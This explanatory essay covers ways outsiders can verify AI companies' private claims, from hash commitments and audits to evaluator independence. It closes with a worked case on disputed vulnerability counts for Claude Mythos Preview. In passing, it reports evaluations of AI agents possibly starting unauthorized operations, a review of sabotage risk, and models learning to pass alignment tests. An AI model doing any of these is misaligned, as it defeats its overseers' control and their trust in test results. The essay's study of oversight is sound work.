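IBM explained its DES tables 20 years after designing them, and outsiders still have to rely on people connected with the project for the claim that the team knew about the attack in 1974. A company can now give outsiders better evidence without publishing its research. It can publish a dated fingerprint of a hidden document, brief a trusted body, let a reviewer read the unredacted text, let outsiders test the model, or submit to a full audit. With each successive option, the public usually learns more and the company has to trust outsiders with more.

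### Fingerprints of hidden documents

A *hash commitment* is a published fingerprint of a hidden document. It relies on a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. One common formula, SHA-256, always produces 64 characters, and changing a single comma in the file gives a completely different string. A research team would use it like this:

1. The team writes down its finding and adds a long random string.
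2. It runs the whole file through SHA-256 to get the fingerprint.
3. It publishes the fingerprint somewhere that reliably records the date, and keeps the file secret.
4. When it no longer needs secrecy, it publishes the file, including the random string.
5. Anyone can run the file through SHA-256 and compare the result with the old fingerprint.

The random string prevents guessing. If the file contained only "the model passed" or "the model failed", anyone could fingerprint both sentences and see which one matched.

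To cheat, the team would need two different files with the same fingerprint, so it could later reveal whichever suited it. The best known way to find such a pair takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts. At a billion billion attempts a second, that would take roughly ten trillion years.

A matching fingerprint therefore shows that the exact text existed by the date the fingerprint was published. The text may still be false. Surgisphere, for example, could have published a valid fingerprint of its hospital database. A team can also publish many fingerprints and open only the flattering ones. To appear to have predicted five yes-or-no results, it can write all 32 possible sets of predictions, publish a fingerprint of each in a different place, and later open only the one whose predictions came true. To prevent this, the team has to announce in advance how many fingerprints it is publishing and when it will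 open them.

An unopened fingerprint should barely change a reader's view of whether a result is sound, though it will settle later arguments about who knew what and when. A missed deadline for opening it is more informative. Suppose, using invented rates, that teams open 90% of their commitments to sound results on time and 30% of their commitments to flawed ones. A missed deadline then has a likelihood ratio of 70/10, or 7, and raises a 30% chance of a flawed result to 75%. But a security team may have a good reason to miss a deadline if a software maker is slow to fix a flaw. Such delays could affect the fingerprints Anthropic published for software flaws found by its model Claude Mythos Preview.

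### Confirmation by a body that has seen more

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on December 5, in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies described the weaknesses as mathematical, which means the weaknesses have always existed. They did not name any algorithm, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Before the announcement, they told the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose.

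Outsiders can't check a claim like this from five paragraphs of text, so they have to rely on people who know more. The Record reported that month, in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed, after a briefing from the US, that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. Like the companies, the agency saw no immediate threat.

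This makes it very likely that the weaknesses are real. Suppose a reader was 80% confident beforehand, and the British agency would confirm a real discovery half the time and a mistaken one only 2% of the time. A confirmation then has a likelihood ratio of 25, which raises the odds from 4:1 to 100:1, or about 99%. Such a high ratio is reasonable because specialists who have the details can check a mathematical attack conclusively, though they could hardly do the same for a claim that a model has no dangerous aims.

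The calculation depends on the agency having done its own check. If it only repeated what the Americans told it, its confirmation adds little to theirs. The British agency belongs to GCHQ, which works closely with the NSA, and an earlier generation of cryptographers learned from Dual EC that an official endorsement can be worth very little. But in that case the NSA was telling people that a random number generator was safe. A warning from an eavesdropping agency is more believable than a reassurance, because the agency gives something up when it tells people to abandon a cipher it might be able to break.

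The confirmation doesn't settle how serious the problem is. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), three US federal bodies, including the NSA, stated on December 2 that there was no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice that day, the NSA described the discoveries as "a significant threat" to the encryption that keeps sensitive information safe. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. They may both be true, because a spy can store an encrypted message now and read it years later, which matters far more to a government than to an online shopper. But an outsider can't tell whether the agencies meant that.

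Nor does the joint statement make clear whether the two companies found the same weaknesses. If they did, each discovery supports the other.

The companies' behavior is also useful evidence. Both are moving their own systems to the newer *post-quantum* standards, which rest on different mathematics, by the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. This is expensive, so they are unlikely to be doing it for publicity.

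The discovery probably doesn't undermine hash commitments. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that the findings do not affect the US post-quantum standards, one of which is a signature method built entirely from hash functions, including SHA-256.

The companies might eventually offer stronger proof without revealing their methods. If a weakness lets someone forge digital signatures, an outsider could generate a new key pair, publish only the public key, and challenge the companies to sign a message so that the signature matches that key. A valid signature would prove to everyone that the attack works. But it would also reveal which algorithm is weak, and the test would work only if the attack is already practical, so the companies have understandable reasons not to do it yet.

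### Access without publication

In *Structured access* (2022), Toby Shevlane argued for letting people use an AI system through an online service while the developer keeps the model itself and can limit what they do with it. This is a middle option between releasing a model and keeping it private, the two choices developers had tended to consider. Shevlane was mainly concerned with how to deploy AI safely, but the same arrangement can let outsiders study a model that they are not allowed to copy.

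In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager asked what outside researchers would need from structured access. They found that ordinary commercial access was too limited for much of the research people wanted to do and recommended that developers build a separate interface for researchers.

In March 2025 the same two researchers and Michael Osborne pointed out a complication. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation of proprietary AI systems*, described a problem of *mutual privacy*, in which the developer and the evaluator each need something that the other has reason to hide. They defined it with sets. Let *P*ₘ be what the model's owner wants to keep private and *R*ₑ what the evaluator requires. Let *P*ₑ be what the evaluator wants to keep private and *R*ₘ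 what the owner requires. There is a mutual privacy problem when both pairs overlap:

*P*ₘ ∩ *R*ₑ ≠ ∅ and *P*ₑ ∩ *R*ₘ ≠ ∅

A developer may fear theft, copyright claims or misuse if it lets an evaluator inspect the model's internal workings, its training data or a version without safeguards. Less attention goes to the evaluator's need to hide test questions from the developer so that they don't end up in training data. This is hard when the model runs on the developer's computers, because the developer could see every question. Bucknall and colleagues note that this is why OpenAI's o3 was tested only on the "semi-private" version of the ARC-AGI puzzle test and never on the fully hidden one. Yet a developer that gets a bad score will reasonably want to see the questions before accepting it.

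Some of these conflicts are easier to resolve than others. An evaluator has to know which version of a model it is testing, since a developer could submit one version and release another, but the developer may not want to describe the version in detail. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary label that identifies it and reveals nothing else. A fingerprint of the model file would do this, and would have made it easier to see that the o3 in OpenAI's FrontierMath announcement was not the o3 that it later released. There is no similarly simple way for an evaluator to study a training dataset without seeing it. Bucknall and colleagues explore cryptography and special hardware as solutions, and conclude that existing arrangements do a poor job, especially of protecting evaluators.

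Developers also have to worry about leaks from the evaluator. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. METR's *Updates* still disclose two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive.

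### Reading the unredacted report

METR has published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, or sections of them, since October 2025. For the first, a pilot, METR read the unredacted report and an unredacted draft of a critical review by an internal Anthropic team, sent the company written questions, and interviewed key employees. For its March 2026 review of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work, METR again had access to the unredacted report. It judged Anthropic's redactions on four criteria, including their general scope and whether METR agreed with the stated reasons for them.

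It is valuable for an outside reviewer to judge whether information was rightly withheld, since the public can see only that something is missing. METR has not always done this. When it updated its review of the February 2026 report, METR had seen the five redacted passages but did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave out other nonpublic evidence.

That review was also the most critical. In the original version, published in May, METR did not think that Anthropic's section on automated research adequately supported its conclusion about catastrophic risk. This is a reporting criticism, but Anthropic could not answer it by pointing to passages missing from the public version, because METR had seen more than the public. METR then updated its review in anticipation of changes to Anthropic's report. It published both versions, with an appendix on the differences, so readers can see what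 changed after the company responded.

A reviewer with access to a private report can catch a public statement that is more definite than the report itself. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two seemed plausible. Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Readers would have taken the public sentence, though not false, to rule out a speedup above two, which Anthropic had privately left open.

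Reviews vary widely in depth. Jurkovic and colleagues described their October 2026 review of the misalignment section as relatively lightweight, and reported that they made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments and changed no conclusions. METR's study of AI research at Anthropic, published two weeks later, was much deeper. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company for eleven weeks, and that they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and headcount.

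Even with all this access, METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup had been closer to 1.3 or 3 than to 2. When it included other developers' models in its analysis of test scores, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4, and it had two possible explanations for the drop. If a skeptic had said in October that nobody could know how much faster Anthropic was getting, they would have been closer to the truth than the redactions might suggest.

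Anthropic redacted much of the study's evidence but could not conceal that it had, because METR had secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic used its power to redact and whether any finding depended significantly on redacted information. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see roughly how much was withheld, which they usually can't with a company's own report.

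A review of a document can show that a summary matches a fuller text, but not that the fuller text is right. If the testers accidentally misdescribed the test in the internal report, a reviewer with nothing else to read will probably miss the error.

### Testing the model directly

Outsiders who can run their own tests don't have to trust a company's description of its results. METR's most recent pre-release test was of Claude Opus 5.5, in September 2026. METR had gone further in an earlier pilot study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, by testing the most capable models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. The companies let METR read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small unauthorized operations, but could not have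 made them hard to shut down.

Governments run such tests too. In December 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes, since renamed CAISI and the AI Security Institute, published results from a joint pre-release test of OpenAI's o1. On 40 publicly available hacking challenges, o1 solved 45%, compared with 35% for the best other model they tested. The institutes stressed that their time was limited and their findings were preliminary. The British institute has also written that its tests are not comprehensive and that it does not aim to declare any system safe.

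Direct tests are much better at proving that a model can do something than at proving that it can't. If o1 solves a challenge, the testers know it can, but if it fails, they may have used the wrong tools or run out of time. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has some dangerous ability. If testers would detect that ability 60% of the time when it exists, a negative result lowers the chance to about 9%. If they would detect it 90% of the time, a negative result lowers the chance to about 2%. The higher detection rate might come from an extra month of testing or a version of the model that doesn't refuse to answer, so a reader needs to know how much access the testers had before deciding what a negative result means.

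### From testing to auditing

An auditor examines the company as well as the model. It checks whether the company follows its own rules, whether its published reports match its records, and whether anyone has hidden an incident. To do this properly, the auditor has to choose what to look at, because a company that selects the documents can leave out the awkward ones.

In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed such a system in *Frontier AI Auditing*, with four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time, while at the highest they monitor the company continuously with methods designed to work even if it is trying to deceive them. The scale is useful because "independently audited" could otherwise describe an audit at any of these levels.

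Companies have since promised to move in this direction. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that METR had begun to receive this access. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. The review by Jurkovic and colleagues took place under the older terms, which allowed a veto.

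OpenAI made a similar pledge when its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside assessors employee-level access. Two months later, on November 16, it signed agreements with four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that these agreements fall short of Altman's promise, though he welcomes them and thinks the assessors were well chosen.

A full audit needs an agreed standard, like the one accountants have for certifying a company's cash balance, and AI safety doesn't have one. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies do not yet make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. She works for METR but was giving her own views. Researchers can't yet reliably measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and a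 model that scores well on a test of its aims may have only learned to pass the test. For now, an AI auditor could confirm that a company ran the tests it promised, but not that passing them makes a model safe.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay for their work.

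### Can evaluators judge companies they depend on?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it isn't, because METR has too few staff, too many ties to Anthropic, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't tell its supervisor to leave. Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. He thinks an accountant with ties that close would have to withdraw from an audit.

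METR's list of its model evaluations fits the claim that METR depends on companies for access. It worked with the developer on 12 of the 15 evaluations. The other three, done without any company involvement, were all of Chinese models that anyone could download.

METR's main reply is that it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers. It does accept large numbers of free tokens, the units in which AI companies sell use of their models, from those companies. It also raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could presumably survive losing any one company's goodwill. But a developer can still refuse access to an unreleased model, however much money METR has, so the reply does not fully answer the objection.

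METR has been unusually frank about how its need for good relationships with companies affected its four-company pilot. It said this need influenced its decision to let any company withdraw silently before approving the use of its information. A fifth company could therefore have joined, disliked what METR found and left without the public knowing. METR said the need also made it slower to challenge redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. METR still stood by its conclusions and noted that the companies had no right to approve the report as a whole.

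Readers should believe METR about this, since the admission is against its interest. They can then adjust for the bias rather than discard the reviews. Suppose an independent reviewer would respond favorably to 90% of sound results and 30% of flawed ones, while a reviewer who needs the company's goodwill would respond favorably to 95% and 60%. If a reader starts with a 30% chance of a flaw, praise from the independent reviewer lowers it to about 13%, but praise from the dependent one lowers it only to 21%. Criticism raises it to 75% if it comes from the independent reviewer and 77% if it comes from the dependent one. Dependence therefore makes praise much less reassuring but does not weaken criticism. METR's complaint in May that Anthropic had not supported its conclusion deserves full weight, while its agreement in November that the risk was low deserves somewhat less.

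Hiring a large commercial firm may not help. Anthropic's conditions for independence rule out evaluators who own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Accenture, its partner in the September agreement, makes money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. A firm with that much at stake in the partnership may be no freer to criticize Anthropic than a nonprofit that needs access.

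The table applies these ideas to a private result that had a 30% chance of a flaw before the check. In each row, the check found no flaw. The ranges are rough judgments, because nobody has measured how often such checks miss a flaw.

| Check | Likelihood ratio for a flaw | Chance of a flaw afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Published fingerprint, not yet opened | 0.9–1 | 28–30% |
| Confirmation by a briefed body | 0.5–0.8 | 18–26% |
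| Review of the unredacted report | 0.33–0.63 | 13–21% |
| Direct testing by outsiders | 0.2–0.5 | 8–18% |
| Full audit | 0.1–0.3 | 4–11% |

The order can change with the claim. If the British agency checked the mathematics, its confirmation of the weaknesses in cryptography deserves far more weight than its place in the second row would indicate. Direct testing may deserve less weight than its place in the table would indicate if the testers had only a few days.

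### What a reviewer should disclose

To choose a number within these ranges, a reader needs to know who the reviewers were, what they saw and who paid them. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) proposed that every evaluation come with an *audit card*, a short statement of these facts. The card would cover the auditors' identity and expertise, the scope of the evaluation, the methods, the access and resources, the integrity of the process (how the auditors were selected and paid), and any independent review.

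Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports by developers or outside evaluators, published between 2023 and early 2025, from 0 to 2 on each point. They also scored how well the reports acknowledged their limitations, and this had the highest average, 1.30. The averages were 1.25 for scope, 0.35 for access and 0.15 for integrity. Seventeen of the 20 reports, including all three by METR, had no information about how the evaluators were selected or paid. The British institute's report on o1 scored 2 for explaining its limitations and 0 for integrity.

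As with the Stanford index, the scores measure reporting, not quality. A report could get full marks for review by saying that nobody had reviewed it and explaining why. Practice seems to have improved, at least at METR, whose 2026 reviews open with a statement of what the company could veto or redact. If someone else's review has no such statement, it is safer to assume the less favorable end of the range.

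### Testing without an invitation

Outsiders can also test a released model without the company's help, but doing so may break its rules. A researcher who wants to know whether a model will assist a criminal has to make the kinds of requests a criminal might make, and the company may respond by closing the researcher's account or threatening to sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that companies promise not to take legal action against good-faith research and not to suspend the accounts of researchers who follow agreed rules. Without such promises, critics may be afraid to test a model, and the absence of published criticism is then poor evidence that the model is sound.

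The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but a company that signs it can use it to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Signatories whose models could pose large-scale risks agree to test them internally and to have qualified independent evaluators test them too. A company can skip the outside evaluation in two main cases, if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the company looked early for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any.

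Signatories also agree to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to their models after release. They promise not to train on the evaluators' questions without permission, which deals with part of the mutual privacy problem. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators for testing the model or publishing what they find, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules, such as not misusing personal data and giving the company time to fix a flaw.

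The second exception may matter because few organizations can test a frontier model, and the companies now compete for their time. A company that reports finding no qualified evaluator may be telling the truth or may not have looked very hard. Readers can at least check whether it published a call for evaluators, how long the call stayed open, and whether any applicants have complained.

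## A worked case: the dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public because it was so good at hacking. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's launch announcement, claimed that the model had found thousands of *vulnerabilities* (flaws that an attacker could use) that the software's developers had not known about. About 50 organizations got access to the model so that they could repair their software before other people built similar models. The dispute that followed is a good test of the methods described so far because Anthropic kept most of the evidence private at first and has been releasing it in pieces since.

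Outsiders could check very little in April. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) described a few flaws in detail, but more than 99% of those the model had found were still unpatched and had to stay private. They also published 15 hash commitments, far too few to support a claim of thousands. They extrapolated the rest from a sample of 198 of the model's reports. Contractors hired by Anthropic had checked these and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. If that rate held, the model had found more than a thousand other critical flaws and thousands of high-severity ones.

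### Separating the claims

Some of the criticisms were about reporting, mainly that key data were missing. In the AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, complained that Anthropic had given no false-positive rate (how often the model reports a flaw that isn't there) and no comparison with existing automated tools. She added that withholding the model made it harder for experts to validate the claims. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, points out that the model's 244-page system card doesn't give the number of unknown flaws.

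A reader might go further and suspect that most of the reported flaws were not real. Few critics said this outright, but Schneier and David Lie raised the possibility in their essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity*. They noted that other models that catch nearly every real bug also report plausible but nonexistent ones in code that has already been fixed. They argued that without the false-alarm rate, readers couldn't tell whether Anthropic's examples were representative.

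Other critics claimed that the model rated its findings as more serious than they were, that it was no better at finding flaws than earlier tools, or that the announcement was mainly marketing. These claims are easy to confuse, but a company can use a real discovery as an advertisement, and a model can find real flaws and still overrate their severity.

Individual critics also hold mixed views. In his April 13 post, *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, Schneier called the launch "very much a PR play", but he also thought the new models were more capable attackers and that the people panicking were right about the problem. By the end of the month, he was arguing in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) that the technology would favor defenders if they could patch quickly.

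Schneier and Lie also made two slips, both in Anthropic's favor. They wrote that the contractors had agreed with the model's severity rating 198 times, but 198 was the number of reports checked, and the ratings matched exactly in about 176 of them. They also wrote that the model had turned flaws it found in Firefox into 181 usable attacks, but an older model had found those flaws, Mozilla had already fixed them, and the test left out some of the browser's normal defenses.

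### Tests by the British government and Mozilla

The British government's AI Security Institute independently tested the model's hacking ability. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level challenges. It also took over a simulated company network from start to finish in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. On average, it completed 22 of the attack's 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. But the network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the institute could not say whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

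In May the institute tested a newer version, which took over the same network in six of ten attempts and completed a second simulation in three of ten. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) presented this as a model gaining new abilities within a month. But according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the stronger version was the one Anthropic had given its partners on April 7. The institute had apparently used an older version in its first test, so the rapid advance was partly due to the institute later testing a version that partners already had.

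These results are good evidence that the model can attack computers, and Anthropic did not produce them. They don't measure how often it reports flaws that aren't there.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, could say more on that question because its engineers had to fix whatever the model found. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* compares the 271 flaws fixed in Firefox 150 with 22 from an earlier search by Opus 4.6. Mozilla said it had seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. It has also credited "other AI models" alongside Mythos Preview for its recent run of fixes.

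The number of "real" bugs found in the earlier search depends on what "real" means. Opus 4.6 produced 112 reports, and Carlini and colleagues wrote that every one was a true positive, but only 22 of them, about 20%, were security flaws. The rest could still be genuine bugs that are no use to an attacker.

Counting public identifiers gives different totals again. Many vulnerabilities eventually get a CVE number, an entry in a standard public catalogue. Digital Citizen's *Claude Mythos Found 271 Vulnerabilities in Firefox* reports that Mozilla's advisory for Firefox 150 had 41 such entries and credited Claude directly for only three. The article describes the rest of the 271 as less serious problems and general hardening. A skeptic could therefore cite three flaws and an admirer 271 for the same release.

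In April, one commenter on Schneier and Lie's essay saw no flood of critical CVEs getting patched and concluded that there was no evidence for Anthropic's claims. This was too hasty, because security researchers normally give developers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Even if every claim had been true, few CVEs would have appeared within ten days.

### Five reports about curl

Curl is a free program for transferring data, installed on billions of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, had signed up for access to Mythos Preview but never got it, so someone else ran the model on curl's code and sent him the report. On May 11, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His security team spent a few hours on them and accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Three were false positives, describing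 behavior that curl's documentation already covered, and one was an ordinary bug.

Stenberg concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing" and saw no evidence that the model found flaws any better than earlier tools had. He also noted that this was only one project. The rest of the report was much better. It clearly explained about twenty ordinary bugs and had barely any false positives.

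Curl was an unusually hard test. Other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months, so most of the easy flaws were gone. But SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* describes a later release that fixed 18 vulnerabilities, four of medium severity and 14 of low, which a community effort had found after the Mythos scan. That supports Stenberg's view that the model was not far ahead of other tools, although many people searching for weeks would probably find more than a single scan by any tool would.

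### Anthropic's figures in May

On May 22 Anthropic published a much fuller count in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). The model had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six outside security firms engaged by Anthropic, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and 1,094 (62.4%) to be high or critical.

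Anthropic had now answered part of Khlaaf's criticism, with results worse than the April sample had suggested. If reviewers had continued to agree with 89% of the model's ratings, about 89% of the flaws it rated severe should have kept that rating. Only 69% did, even excluding the flaws that weren't real. Anthropic applied the 62.4% to all 6,202 and estimated that the model had found nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws in open-source software, so its original claim of thousands still held.

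The partners had found more than ten thousand high or critical flaws in their own software, according to the same update. The Next Web's figure of 10,000 *critical* flaws seems to be a careless version of this total. Each partner judged its own findings, and no outsider has checked the total.

By then, developers had patched only 75 of the 530 severe flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) thought something about the data was "fishy". Anthropic said the count was low because the 90 days were not up, it was probably missing some patches, and the volunteers who maintain open-source software were overloaded. Some of them had asked Anthropic to slow down.

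The last of these reasons has independent support. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *curl up 2026 summary* that curl was getting more than one security report a day, twice the 2025 rate, and that he was spending almost all his time on them. Real flaws would also wait in that backlog, so the lack of patches was only weak evidence that the flaws were false. Anthropic's claim that a severe flaw takes two weeks to patch on average doesn't contradict this, because the average presumably covers only flaws already patched.

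### Is it better than other models?

In the same June post, Schneier called it "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. A commenter, Chris Drake, replied that nobody could say that without the data Schneier was complaining about not having. The criticism of Anthropic's secrecy was reasonable, but the lack of data also weakens confident denials.

Three days later, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence. It distinguished finding a flaw from writing an *exploit*, a working attack that uses the flaw. Epoch combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, mostly measuring exploit writing, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval from 3 to 13 months. The benchmark results came from many organizations, including the AI companies themselves.

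Epoch was much less sure about finding flaws. Across 21 organizations, newly published high or critical vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had given its partners and others up to $100 million in credits to use the model, so they may have found more simply because they searched more. Epoch also reported the security company Aisle's claim that even some small public models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Schneier had put it more strongly, writing that Aisle had replicated the vulnerabilities Anthropic found. Recognizing a flaw that someone else has found may well be easier than finding it in a large program.

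One of Anthropic's own tests partly controls for effort. Carlini and colleagues gave each model one run at about 7,000 starting points in open-source software and counted the crashes it caused. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the two mildest severity levels, while two older models each caused roughly 250 to 275. This suggests extra searching is not the whole explanation. But the test is private, and one run with the newer model may have cost more.

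Newport suggested in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* that Mythos might be little more than Opus 4.6 tuned for a few benchmarks. The British results make that hard to believe. A reader who followed his more general advice, to discount AI companies' claims almost entirely, would have been right about severity but wrong about exploits.

### What the maintainers thought

A program's maintainers are best placed to judge whether a flaw in it matters. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examined maintainers' verdicts using Anthropic's public ledger of its findings. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings.

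Maintainers therefore accepted between 47% and 56% of Claude's severe ratings, depending on how many flaws they rated severe when Claude hadn't. The firms' figure of 62.4% in May was somewhat high by the maintainers' standards, though the two groups weren't rating exactly the same flaws. Maintainers may sometimes play down problems in their own software, but they also know which parts of it an attacker could reach. If their ratings are typical, about 2,600 to 3,200 of the 6,202 severe flaws in the May count would still deserve the label.

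By then, Anthropic claimed that 91.4% of the reviewed findings were real. Garrity doubted this too, because the ledger had 245 withdrawn findings and two duplicates but only 202 fixed ones. These counts are less damning than they look, because the withdrawn findings made up 9% of the ledger's 2,736 entries, about what a 91.4% success rate would predict even if all of them were false. Most of the other entries were still waiting for a maintainer, and withdrawing a bad report may be quicker than fixing a real flaw.

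More awkwardly, Garrity found that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched flaws, while the ledger listed only the 202. He suspected that AI had helped compile the ledger and that people had not reviewed it carefully enough. The mismatch is a reason not to rely on small differences between Anthropic's totals, but it doesn't show that the reported flaws aren't real.

### Why 94.2% doesn't apply to everything

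On November 2, Anthropic's dashboard (2026) showed 37,966 candidate flaws found by Mythos Preview and other Claude models. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 6,009 (94.2%) valid. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers and knew of 629 that had been patched.

The 94.2% share of real flaws applies only to the 17% of the 37,966 candidates that the firms had reviewed, and they had given priority to the severe ones. If all the unreviewed candidates were false, the overall share would be 16%, and if they were all real it would be 99%. The true share is presumably well inside that range, but the 94.2% isn't enough to locate it. Reviewing severe candidates first could have pushed the figure up or down, because the model's most serious claims may be more accurate than its others or more often exaggerated.

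Anthropic also chose and hired the firms. They had some reason to please a client, but they also had reason to be careful, since maintainers would later read their reports and could embarrass them. "Valid" is also a generous category. It includes real bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, perhaps because attackers can't normally reach that part of the code. Anthropic explains this on the dashboard and recommends the number of patches as a more reliable but slower measure.

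The 94.2% doesn't cover most of the flaws that Anthropic has reported. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 (63%) to maintainers without the outside check, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings, and it warns that these may include false positives. In April, Carlini and colleagues wrote that contractors validated every report before it was sent.

The curl results are another reason for caution. If 94.2% of findings were real everywhere, a batch of five would contain three or more false ones only about 0.2% of the time. So either curl is unusual or its maintainers are stricter than the firms, and probably both. In a program with few flaws left, a larger share of findings will be false even if the model makes mistakes no more often.

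### A probability for one claim

Take the claim that most of the flaws Anthropic has reported are not genuine bugs. In April, a reader could reasonably have given this claim a higher starting probability than the 10–30% suggested earlier for a wrong main conclusion. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), AI-written security reports had until recently been known mostly as "unwanted slop". Suppose the reader started at 40%, or odds of 2:3.

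The main evidence since then is that the outside firms judged more than 90% of the findings they reviewed to be real. Suppose there was an 80% chance of such a result if most reported flaws are real, and a 10% chance if most are not, because the firms were too lenient or saw an unrepresentative selection. The evidence is then eight times likelier if the claim is false:

2:3 × 1:8 = 2:24, or about 8%

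A reader who trusts the firms less might put the chances at 75% and 25%. The evidence is then only three times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true, so the odds become 2:9 and the probability that the claim is true is about 18%. Both readers should reject the claim, and they can see that they disagree about how much to trust the firms.

The figures of 90.6% in May, 91.4% in September and 94.2% in November mostly describe one growing set of findings, judged by firms that Anthropic engaged, so updating again for each one would be a mistake. Treating them as three independent pieces of evidence, each with a ratio of eight, would push the probability down to about 0.1%, which is far too confident.

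The reported totals provide a rough check. Firms had judged 1,862 of the 5,087 reported flaws to be real. If they were right about those, at least 79% of the 3,225 unchecked reports would have to be false for most of the total to be false. This is possible, but the model's error rate would have to be nearly four-fifths on the unchecked reports despite being close to zero on the checked ones.

These numbers don't apply to the stricter claim that most of the reported flaws are not *vulnerabilities*. Curl's team accepted only one of five as a vulnerability, and most of Opus 4.6's Firefox reports were real bugs that didn't affect security. A reader assessing that claim should start from a new prior and give the maintainers' verdicts much more weight.

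### Scoring two forecasts from April

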